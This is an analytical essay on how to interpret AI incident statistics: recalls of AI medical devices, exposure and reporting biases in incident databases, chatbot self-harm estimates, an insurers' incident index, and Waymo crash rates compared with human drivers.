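A recall is more like a recorded failure than a death, because a recalled device may stay in use. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* explains that the FDA's definition of a recall covers correcting a product as well as removing it. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

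Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that devices with reported adverse events were recalled more often (14 of 36, or 39%) than devices without them (26 of 655, or 4%). If every recall had permanently removed the device, the share of devices with reported adverse events would have fallen from 5.2% (36 of 691) to 3.4% (22 of 651), even though no device had become safer. Recalls and adverse events may be linked partly because widely used devices give users more chances to report a problem.

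### What early recalls can show

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance. They suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures. The data show that some devices reached the market with faults that soon became apparent, but the 43% figure is a poor measure of how much riskier the first year is than later ones.

Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single faulty device could contribute many events. Their survival figures imply that all 79 recalls within a device's first year came from only about 30 devices.

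The devices are also young. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) report in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the number the FDA authorises has been rising year by year. This growth alone raises the share of recalls that happen early in a device's life, even if the risk of recall never changes with age.

This complicates a comparison by Lee and colleagues, who describe the 43% as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, citing *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). Dubin and colleagues followed 28,246 devices, cleared in similar numbers each year, for two to 12 years. The average follow-up was about seven years, so the first year made up 1/7, or 14%, of the total time at risk. If the number of new AI devices grew by 40% a year (an invented rate), the first year would make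 up 1 − 1/1.4 = 29% of their time at risk. Even if every device had the same constant recall rate, the share of recalls that came in the first year would be about twice as high for AI devices, just because they were newer.

For the same reason, the lower overall share of AI devices recalled in Dubin and colleagues' study (6.3% compared with 10.7%) does not establish that they are safer.

A survival curve deals with this problem by including each device only for the years in which researchers could have observed a recall. Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices went without a recall for one year, 93.5% for three and 91.8% for five. The yearly rates below follow from those figures.

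| Years since clearance | Recall-free at start | Recall-free at end | First recalls per 100 devices per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 96.6% | 3.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9 |

The rate of first recalls falls by about three quarters, so the young age of the device population cannot fully explain the early recalls. The rate may fall because makers fix faults, or because users and regulators watch new devices more closely.

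Selection could also produce the decline. Suppose that 5% of devices have a constant recall rate of 0.8 a year and the other 95% have a constant rate of 0.007 (both invented). The recall-free shares would be 96.6%, 93.5% and 91.8%, the same as in the study. No device's risk changes, but most of the high-rate devices have a recall within two years.

This explanation requires one group to be more than 100 times as risky as the other. The differences Lee and colleagues could measure were much smaller. The odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for others, and 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Hidden differences could be larger, since a serious software fault is either present at launch or not. Selection may therefore explain part of the decline, but these data do not show how much.

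The later rates also leave out devices that have already been recalled, even if doctors still use them, because the curve follows each device only to its first recall. Dubin and colleagues found that 32% of recalled 510(k) devices had more than one recall, so the recall rate for all five-year-old devices in use could be higher than 0.9 per 100.

The curve probably also includes devices that are no longer on sale. Dubin and colleagues give the example of Essure, a sterilisation device that Bayer withdrew without a formal recall. A study based on recalls would count such a product as a survivor. If, hypothetically, 40% of the devices had been withdrawn without a recall by years three to five, the rate among the remaining devices would be 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 per 100. But matching the first year's rate would require about 73% to have been withdrawn, so these withdrawals are unlikely to explain the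 entire decline.

Estimates for older devices are harder to judge. Lee and colleagues extend their curve to 18 years, but the row beneath it labelled as the number at risk appears to repeat the curve's percentages, since it starts at 100 in a study of 950 devices. Readers therefore cannot tell how few devices the later estimates are based on.

A 2026 study points to a steadier risk. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. Like the 43%, that median leaves out recalls that have yet to happen. But Ren and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed the recall rate to rise or fall with a device's age. For a typical radiology device with a clinical study and no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall was 0.31% within 30 days and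 3.69% within 365. The risk grows about 12-fold, as does the time, which implies a nearly constant rate, although Ren and colleagues do not comment on this.

The difference from Lee and colleagues' curve could be a sign of selection. Ren and colleagues' model accounts for known differences between devices, such as whether they include hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. Selection lowers the estimated rate less when a model separates risky devices from safe ones. The evidence is weak because the model also uses problem reports that arrived after authorisation, some of which may have been part of the events that led to the recall.

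### When a new version replaces an old one

These estimates all assume that a device has a clear starting date. For 510(k) devices, a significant change requires a new application, so the changed product gets a new clearance date and starts again at age zero. High-risk devices go through a stricter process, premarket approval. Their makers can file a supplement for a change, and the FDA lists any later recall under the original approval. A changed device can therefore count as new or old depending on which process it went through.

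Software can change a lot while keeping the same name. Several hundred US hospitals used a model from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Johnson and colleagues describe how, after independent researchers found flaws in the model, Epic released a second version with completely different inputs and a different definition of what it was predicting. Epic also recommended training the new version on each hospital's own data. A hospital that switched might have used "the sepsis model" for years, but its experience with the first version would be a poor guide to the second.

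A product can also change its name without changing much else. PredPol sold predictive policing software to many American cities. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and it kept contracts elsewhere. Someone tracking product names would record one system ending and another beginning, while someone tracking deployments would record that the software was no longer used in Los Angeles but was still used in other cities.

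The choice of starting date can determine whether a failure rate appears to fall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new version of a system has 0.10 failures in its first month and 0.02 in each of the next five, before another version replaces it. The monthly rate falls by 80% when time is counted from each version's release, but when time is counted from the start of the deployment, the average stays at (0.10 + 5 × 0.02) / 6 ≈ 0.033 failures per month in every half-year.

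Replacement also often depends on how reliable a version is. If an operator replaces bad versions quickly and keeps good ones, the versions that reach their second year will be unusually reliable. Treating each replacement as ordinary censoring would make versions seem to improve with age, even if none did. Counting the whole deployment as one unit avoids that bias but combines the failures of several models.

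Frequent releases make it harder to detect failures that take a year to appear. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and, as Gangwar notes, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If users move to each new model within weeks, few versions will stay in wide use that long.

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 article on AI in healthcare, proposes that incident reports identify the product and its version, along with the exposure where possible. An analyst who also had the date of each update could measure the age of the version and of the deployment. The reason for each update would also matter, because a replacement after repeated failures is an informative exit, while a scheduled replacement may not be.

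## Do rising incident counts mean rising risk?

The number of recorded AI failures can rise because people use AI more, because each use has become more dangerous, or because a larger share of failures reaches the record. These factors multiply:

recorded count = exposure × harm per use × inclusion probability.

Suppose people use a type of AI system 1 million times in a year, and one use in 100 causes harm. (These numbers are invented.) If 1% of the 10,000 harms reach a database, it gains 100 entries. The next year people use the system twice as often, only one use in 200 causes harm, and 2% of the harms reach the database, which now gains

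2,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 200 entries.

The count has doubled, although each use is half as dangerous and the number of harms is still 10,000. The database would look the same if exposure and inclusion had stayed constant and each use had become twice as dangerous.

### Growth makes failures look early

Growth in the number of systems lowers their average age at failure, just as population growth lowers the average age at death in a cemetery. An analyst who doesn't know the exposure therefore can't avoid the problem by looking at age at failure instead.

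Suppose every deployment has the same constant hazard rate r, and the number of new deployments grows at a rate g per month.

1. Deployments that are now a months old come from a smaller generation. For every deployment launched today, operators launched e^(−ga) back then.
2. A share e^(−ra) of that generation is still running.
3. The survivors fail at rate r, so the number of failures at age a is proportional to re^(−(r + g)a).

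These ages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(r + g). Without growth, the mean is 1/r, the average lifetime of a deployment.

In a static fleet with r = 0.05 per month, the average age at failure is 20 months. A fleet that is twice as safe, with r = 0.025, has deployments that last 40 months on average. But if its launches grow at 0.10 per month, the average age at failure in its records is 1/(0.025 + 0.10) = 8 months. Someone with only the failure records would conclude that the safer systems fail much sooner.

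These rates are invented, but AI use has grown at roughly this pace. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, or about 9% a month. This is only a rough guide to growth in deployments, because it counts users.

Dividing failures by deployment-months solves the problem if all deployments share one constant hazard rate, since the result is r at any rate of growth. It does not fully solve it if their frailty differs. Take Vaupel and Yashin's mixed population again, in which 80% of new deployments fail at a rate of 0.06 and 20% at 0.01. If launches have been steady for a long time, the fleet has 0.030 failures per deployment-month. If launches grow at 0.10 per month, it has

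(0.8 × 0.06/0.16 + 0.2 × 0.01/0.11) / (0.8/0.16 + 0.2/0.11) ≈ 0.047.

The growing fleet's failure rate is more than 50% higher because it contains more young deployments, and selection has had less time to remove the fragile ones. When growth slows, the rate will drift back towards 0.030 even if nobody has made anything safer. An analyst therefore needs the ages of the deployments as well as the total exposure.

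### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues separated exposure from harm when they estimated how often chatbots fail US users who seek support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They first searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) with the help of a language model, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies, and three were broader stories. One of those covered OpenAI's own statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so the company's disclosure added to the count.

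To estimate exposure, they started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, assumed 18% were American, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. They then assumed that 0.15% of users have a relevant conversation in any week, the rate OpenAI had reported for its own users, and added up the monthly totals.

One estimate of harm is the number of conversations each month multiplied by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests of its models. The estimate uses a share of 60% through July 2025, 20% from August, when OpenAI replaced its default model, and 8% from October, when it updated the new one.

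| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, which Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". But the fall comes entirely from OpenAI's tests. They assumed the 2024 share of 60%, and the 2025 share is an average of their three assumed shares, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The estimate cannot show whether a chatbot that did better in tests also did better with real users.

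Other accounts of OpenAI's announcement agree that ChatGPT's replies improved but differ on how much. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards across several mental health topics. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable replies about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, close to the last two shares that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. But KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* reports that clinicians who judged difficult test cases found only 52% fewer problematic answers than with the older model, GPT-4o.

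A 52% drop from 60% would leave a harmful share of 29%, well above the assumed 8%. If we use 29% for every month from August onward and assume the number of users grew linearly during 2025, the harmful share for the whole year is about 43%. Harm per conversation then falls by 29% instead of 44%, and there are about 5 million harmful conversations.

The assumption that 0.15% of users discuss suicide each week affects the estimate of total harm more than the estimate of harm per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of American adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and 2025. If the share of users discussing suicide had also doubled, from 0.075% to 0.15%, there would have been 2 million relevant conversations in 2024, 1.2 million of them harmful. The harmful share would still have fallen from 60% to 33%, but total harm would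 have more than tripled.

Mengesha and colleagues give their "mitigating" verdict a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", in which harm per conversation rises as well as exposure. They assumed a 95% chance that each true harm figure lies between half and twice their estimate, and used a narrower factor of 1.5 for exposure. They drew many random values from these ranges and counted how often each verdict came up. They then moved some of the weight to "unclassifiable" because the trend did not go in the same direction in every draw.

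The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. Before the final adjustment, the same inputs give a probability of about 82% that harm per conversation fell by more than 5%. That number is also hard to interpret, because the calculation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers obtained harm by multiplying exposure by the harmful share. If they overestimated the number of conversations by 30%, they also overestimated the number of harmful conversations by 30%, and the harmful share is unaffected. The weights do not directly measure the main uncertainty, which is whether test results carry over to real conversations.

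### Do stable biases cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than the estimates behind them, because stable biases cancel out when an analyst measures two periods in the same way. If C is the recorded count, E the exposure, h the harm per use and p the inclusion probability, then

C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁).

The last factor equals 1 if the inclusion probability has not changed, even if it is low. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations. If real conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years, both totals are ten times too high, but the 44% fall is still correct.

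The argument is valid, but the chatbot figures suggest that inclusion was far from stable. The AIID gained about 0.8 entries per million harmful conversations in 2024 and 3 per million in 2025, a 3.6-fold increase. An analyst who assumed constant inclusion would have divided the sixfold rise in entries by the threefold rise in exposure and concluded that each conversation had become twice as dangerous. If the analyst had used only the entries about individuals, which rose from two to six, they would have found no change. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the risk per conversation fell by 44%.

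Some of the 3.6-fold increase could reflect worse outcomes instead of better reporting. The entries about individuals concern suicide, self-harm and suicidal thoughts, so they would also increase if harmful replies led to such outcomes more often.

The average inclusion probability can change even if it stays fixed for each type of failure, because the mix of types can change. In the earlier example of six filters between a failure and a database, an acute failure had a 31% chance of inclusion and a diffuse one 0.13%. Suppose there are 100 acute failures and 10,000 diffuse ones in one year, and 200 and 6,000 in the next. Total failures fall by 39%, from 10,100 to 6,200, but new database entries rise by 59%, from 44 to 70.

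Bioarchaeologists face the same problem when they compare cemeteries, because the groups buried there may differ in ways that researchers cannot observe. McFadden and colleagues raise this objection and attribute the continued use of such comparisons to habit. They do not discuss AI, but by inference the objection applies to any comparison between two years of AI use.

Mengesha and colleagues concede two such differences in the chatbot case. They treat conversations as equivalent regardless of the user's age, although most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers. They also apply ChatGPT's figures to every other product, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Character.AI, whose chatbots play personas and are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini,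 the second-largest chatbot.

A change in the mix of products can distort the trend considerably. Suppose other companies' chatbots gave harmful replies in 70% of relevant conversations in both 2024 and 2025, and their share of these conversations rose from 25% to 35% (all three figures are invented). With ChatGPT's rate falling from 60% to 33%, the overall harmful share would have fallen from 62.5% to about 46%, a drop of 26%, compared with 44% for ChatGPT alone. Applying ChatGPT's rates to every chatbot would have caused a small error in 2024 and a large one in 2025, so the errors would not cancel.

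Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify one trend because the data were clearly unstable. They had tried to estimate how often AI-enabled attacks led to data breaches at large financial firms, using annual reports from the telecommunications company Verizon. Between one report and the next, recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 at firms with at least 1,000 employees but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole financial sector. They attribute the fall at large firms mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations supply data to Verizon.

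A record can also start counting a category that it did not previously separate out. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 had a section on AI for the first time, and about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI. The lack of such a section in the previous report does not mean that there was no AI fraud in the year it covered.

### How publicity affects reports

Publicity can change the share of incidents that get recorded. Drug safety researchers have studied this effect in databases where doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. They call the resulting rise in reports "stimulated reporting" or "notoriety bias".

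In 2017 New Zealand's drug-funding agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. This case is especially useful because exposure probably changed little. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) compared reports of side effects before and after the news media covered patients' complaints.

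Before the media coverage, the national centre received an average of six reports a month. This rose to about 26 a month after newspaper articles in early 2018, and to 79 a month during four months of television coverage later that year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Once the coverage ended, reports returned to roughly their earlier level.

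A count can therefore rise 13-fold without a comparable change in exposure. But MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect experience it or blame the drug for an ordinary symptom. Publicity may thus have increased the harm per use as well as the probability that a harm was recorded.

Something similar could happen with AI, although this is an inference from the drug evidence. After reading about a chatbot's dangerous replies, people may test other chatbots or copy the misuse. Three of the 12 AIID entries for 2025 described safety tests of chatbots. News coverage may have encouraged such tests, and each report of a harmful result can become another entry.

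The evidence is less clear for semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. European regulators began reviewing its psychiatric safety in July 2023. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) found that panic attacks accounted for 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports to the FDA in 2018–2022 and 42.0 in 2023–2024. The share rose from 3.7 to 10.9 for dulaglutide, a similar drug, and fell from 5.8 to 3.7 for empagliflozin, a different type of diabetes drug.

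In pooled trials, 3 of 2,116 people taking semaglutide had panic attacks, compared with 2 of 1,261 taking a placebo. There were too few cases to rule out a modest effect, but there was no sign of a large one. Melamed and colleagues think the pattern suggests notoriety bias but doesn't prove it, because the kinds of people taking the drug may also have changed. Comparing panic attack reports with all semaglutide reports accounts for growth in the number of users, but not for such a change.

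*Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, a study of semaglutide and related drugs, also links a rise in psychiatric reports to the European review. But its trend analysis fits that explanation poorly, since reports were already rising before the turning point in late 2023 and levelled off afterwards. The signals for suicidal thoughts were stronger in reports from health professionals alone, so the study does not rule out a real effect of the drugs alongside the effect of publicity.

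Official warnings often have little effect on the number of reports. In *Stimulated reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined FDA alerts about 100 drugs and found that reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and after 25 sham alerts used for comparison. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) studied 11 substances that European regulators had placed on a public list for extra monitoring. They found a gradual increase in reports but no immediate jump.

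The studies are compatible if prominent stories about individual patients affect reporting much more than routine notices do. Much of the coverage of chatbots and suicide resembles the New Zealand television stories, with named victims and grieving families. Publicity also affects AI databases more than drug databases, because the AIID and the OECD's monitor depend mainly on the news, while a doctor can report a side effect that no journalist has heard of. Media attention can therefore affect both whether people come forward and whether their cases reach a database.

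### An incident index for insurers

If publicity increases the share of incidents that gets recorded, a growing count exaggerates the growth in harm. That share can also fall, for example when failures become too common to be newsworthy, and then the count understates the growth. This possibility matters for an index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents. The index was meant to be an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

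Their incident index averages four series, each scaled to equal 1 in its first year where the data allow. One counts AIID incidents involving generative or other advanced AI, and another counts lawsuits. The remaining two combine figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as reports of child abuse material and, in Anthropic's case, banned accounts. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models, with spending given double weight.

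Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio with each series removed in turn, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level, so the decline does not depend on any one series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations they tried. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and relied on company figures with large gaps in 2023.

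These checks would not reveal a bias that several series share. If harm per use had stayed the same and the inclusion probability had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have fallen just as much. That is a large drop, but the chatbot figures above imply a 3.6-fold rise within a year. Volunteers supply the AIID's reports and a small team edits them, so the database probably could not grow 19-fold in two years to keep up with usage.

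Trout and colleagues recognise most of these problems. They expect media attention to raise the AIID's count and growing familiarity with AI to lower it, and suspect that under-reporting is the larger effect. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers and legal theories as well as on harm. Companies find more violations when they invest more in detection, and their figures include misuse they stopped, which would make the real decline steeper than the measured one. Trout and colleagues also warn that three yearly data points are too few to establish a statistical trend and that the incident index combines very different things.

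The choice of exposure measure matters as much as the choice of incidents. Business spending on model access grew 25-fold over the period, while AIID incidents roughly doubled, so incidents per dollar spent fell to 8.7% of their starting level. But spending 25 times as much does not necessarily give systems 25 times as many chances to cause harm. The amount of processing is also a poor measure of exposure, because newer models can use far more of it to answer the same question.

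The only comparison within a single company suggests a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and related reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison covers one year instead of two, and better detection could have hidden a larger improvement. Still, it is a reason to treat the 80% decline as an upper-end estimate, rather than a measurement, of how much safer each use has become.

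For an insurer, even a correct count of incidents per use would be incomplete, because a wrong refund and a death each count as one incident. Trout and colleagues point out that the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If, hypothetically, incidents per use fell to a fifth while the average loss per incident rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double.

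## How far can crash statistics for automated cars be trusted?

Automated cars have better exposure data than almost any other AI system. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver, and a federal order requires it to report crashes. Its crash rate is therefore easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide what to compare that rate with.

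In the newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers on all three measures: any injury, a serious injury or death, and an airbag deployment. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with airbag deployments were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

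Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer with airbag deployments and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The last figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

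| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as would be expected with human drivers. Yet rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with only a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

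Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That rate is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference.

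### What companies must report

Both studies take their data on Waymo's crashes from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers both self-driving cars and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises.

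NHTSA has amended its Standing General Order on crash reporting three times. At first, operators of self-driving cars had to report any physical contact. The second amendment gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as engaged (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

The third amendment has applied since 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. For self-driving cars, it set a property damage threshold for reporting, closer to the one for police reports. For driver assistance, companies no longer have to report a crash just because their car needed a tow, a change that Consumer Reports criticised. They must still report crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.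 The reporting form lost its postcode field in June 2025 and regained it in September. In 2026 NHTSA invited comments, due by 25 June, on extending and modifying the order, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*.

Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of 736 earlier reports described crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, so the higher damage threshold could by itself greatly reduce the number of reports.

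The order also does not require companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating companies' regulatory filings as safety evaluations and describes studies that adjust for exposure as stronger evidence.

Even simple fields in the federal file can mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that selecting crashes with no driver or operator from 2021 to 2024 yields 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. This filter misses driverless cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, because Cruise listed them as having a remote operator. Towing is also a poor sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies tow automated cars that cannot resume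 driving even when the damage is slight.

### How much the human benchmark matters

A fair comparison has to count the same kind of event for automated cars as for other traffic. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An automated fleet's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with the rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

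Abraham and colleagues compared 1.67 incidents per million miles for automated cars with about 2.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers. The human rate is too low because it counts only crashes reported to police. They also divided automated-car incidents from several places by miles driven only in California, a mismatch they acknowledge.

The other choices matter as much. In the table below, the 68% and the first 82% are published results, and the rest are recalculations from the same studies.

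| Crashes | Choice | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All severities, to 2024 | Count every federal report | 83% higher |
| | Count those a person would or might report | 68% lower |
| | Count only those a person would clearly report | 88% lower |
| With injuries, to June 2026 | Correct for unreported human crashes and match locations | 82% lower |
| | Leave out the correction | 74% lower |
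| | Use Phoenix's human rate everywhere | 66% lower |
| | Treat empty cars as if they were occupied | 72% lower |

The severity threshold has the largest effect. Teoh and colleagues included 64 of 372 reports about driverless Waymo cars. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about 25 of these incidents and might have told them about the other 39.

They consider their method conservative, partly because only 68% of the reports in the clearest group mentioned police involvement. But 16% of the reports they had judged too minor also mentioned it. Across all companies, that 16% amounts to about 92 crashes, slightly more than in the other two groups combined. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless cars gives about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a rate 59% below the human one. This is probably too pessimistic, since police may take more interest in a minor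 crash when it involves a robotaxi, and police involvement does not always produce a crash report.

To account for unreported crashes, Waymo divides the police-reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, because a federal estimate says 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit every city. Waymo does not correct the airbag benchmark this way, and the reduction there is also 82%, so the overall result does not depend on the correction.

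*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculates local human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, so that automated cars can be compared with human drivers in the same areas. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to weight those rates towards the areas where the fleet drives most. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison.

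Much of the disagreement about San Francisco comes from the choice of area for the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is about 4.6 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.3 in the study by Teoh and colleagues. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks are almost identical. Using the wider area probably made the human rate for San Francisco too low and helps explain why Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35% lower in that city.

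### Critics and replies

Some critics object that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang examined 167 more serious driverless crashes from several companies and found injuries in 44% of those with people in the automated car, 14% of those where it was empty and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between automated and human crashes.

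If Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often as its occupied ones, its injury crashes would have been roughly 56% higher, which gives the 72% reduction in the table. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction to about 59%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments show a similar reduction. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, but they do make the reduction in injury crashes look larger than it is.

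The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower rate than this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo argues that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for newer ones. The study accounts for the age of the cars, but doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

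Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' trade association NAMIC is still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims.

Everyone who uses the federal file also depends on what companies write in it. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact implied that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model given the companies' descriptions classified only seven of them that way. Cruise had to accept a consent order from NHTSA after it failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo considers it highly unlikely that any of its injury or airbag crashes are missing, because the reporting rules are strict and its sensors detect even slight contact. This argument addresses accidental omissions better than slanted descriptions.

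### Different cities, hours and software

Waymo's overall 82% reduction in injury crashes combines cities with very different human crash rates. Waymo's own injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco, 65% in Los Angeles, and 68% in Phoenix and Los Angeles together. If Waymo expanded mainly into cities where people crash less, its overall reduction would shrink even if its cars drove just as well as before.

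Small samples from one city can be useless. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, but Waymo had only two relevant crashes there in about 560,000 miles. After 21 million miles in the city, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so its crash record is little evidence of how safely its cars drive in snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the fleet drives only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

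The time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Human drivers crash more often per mile at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, the human benchmark is too low. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks for different hours and days.

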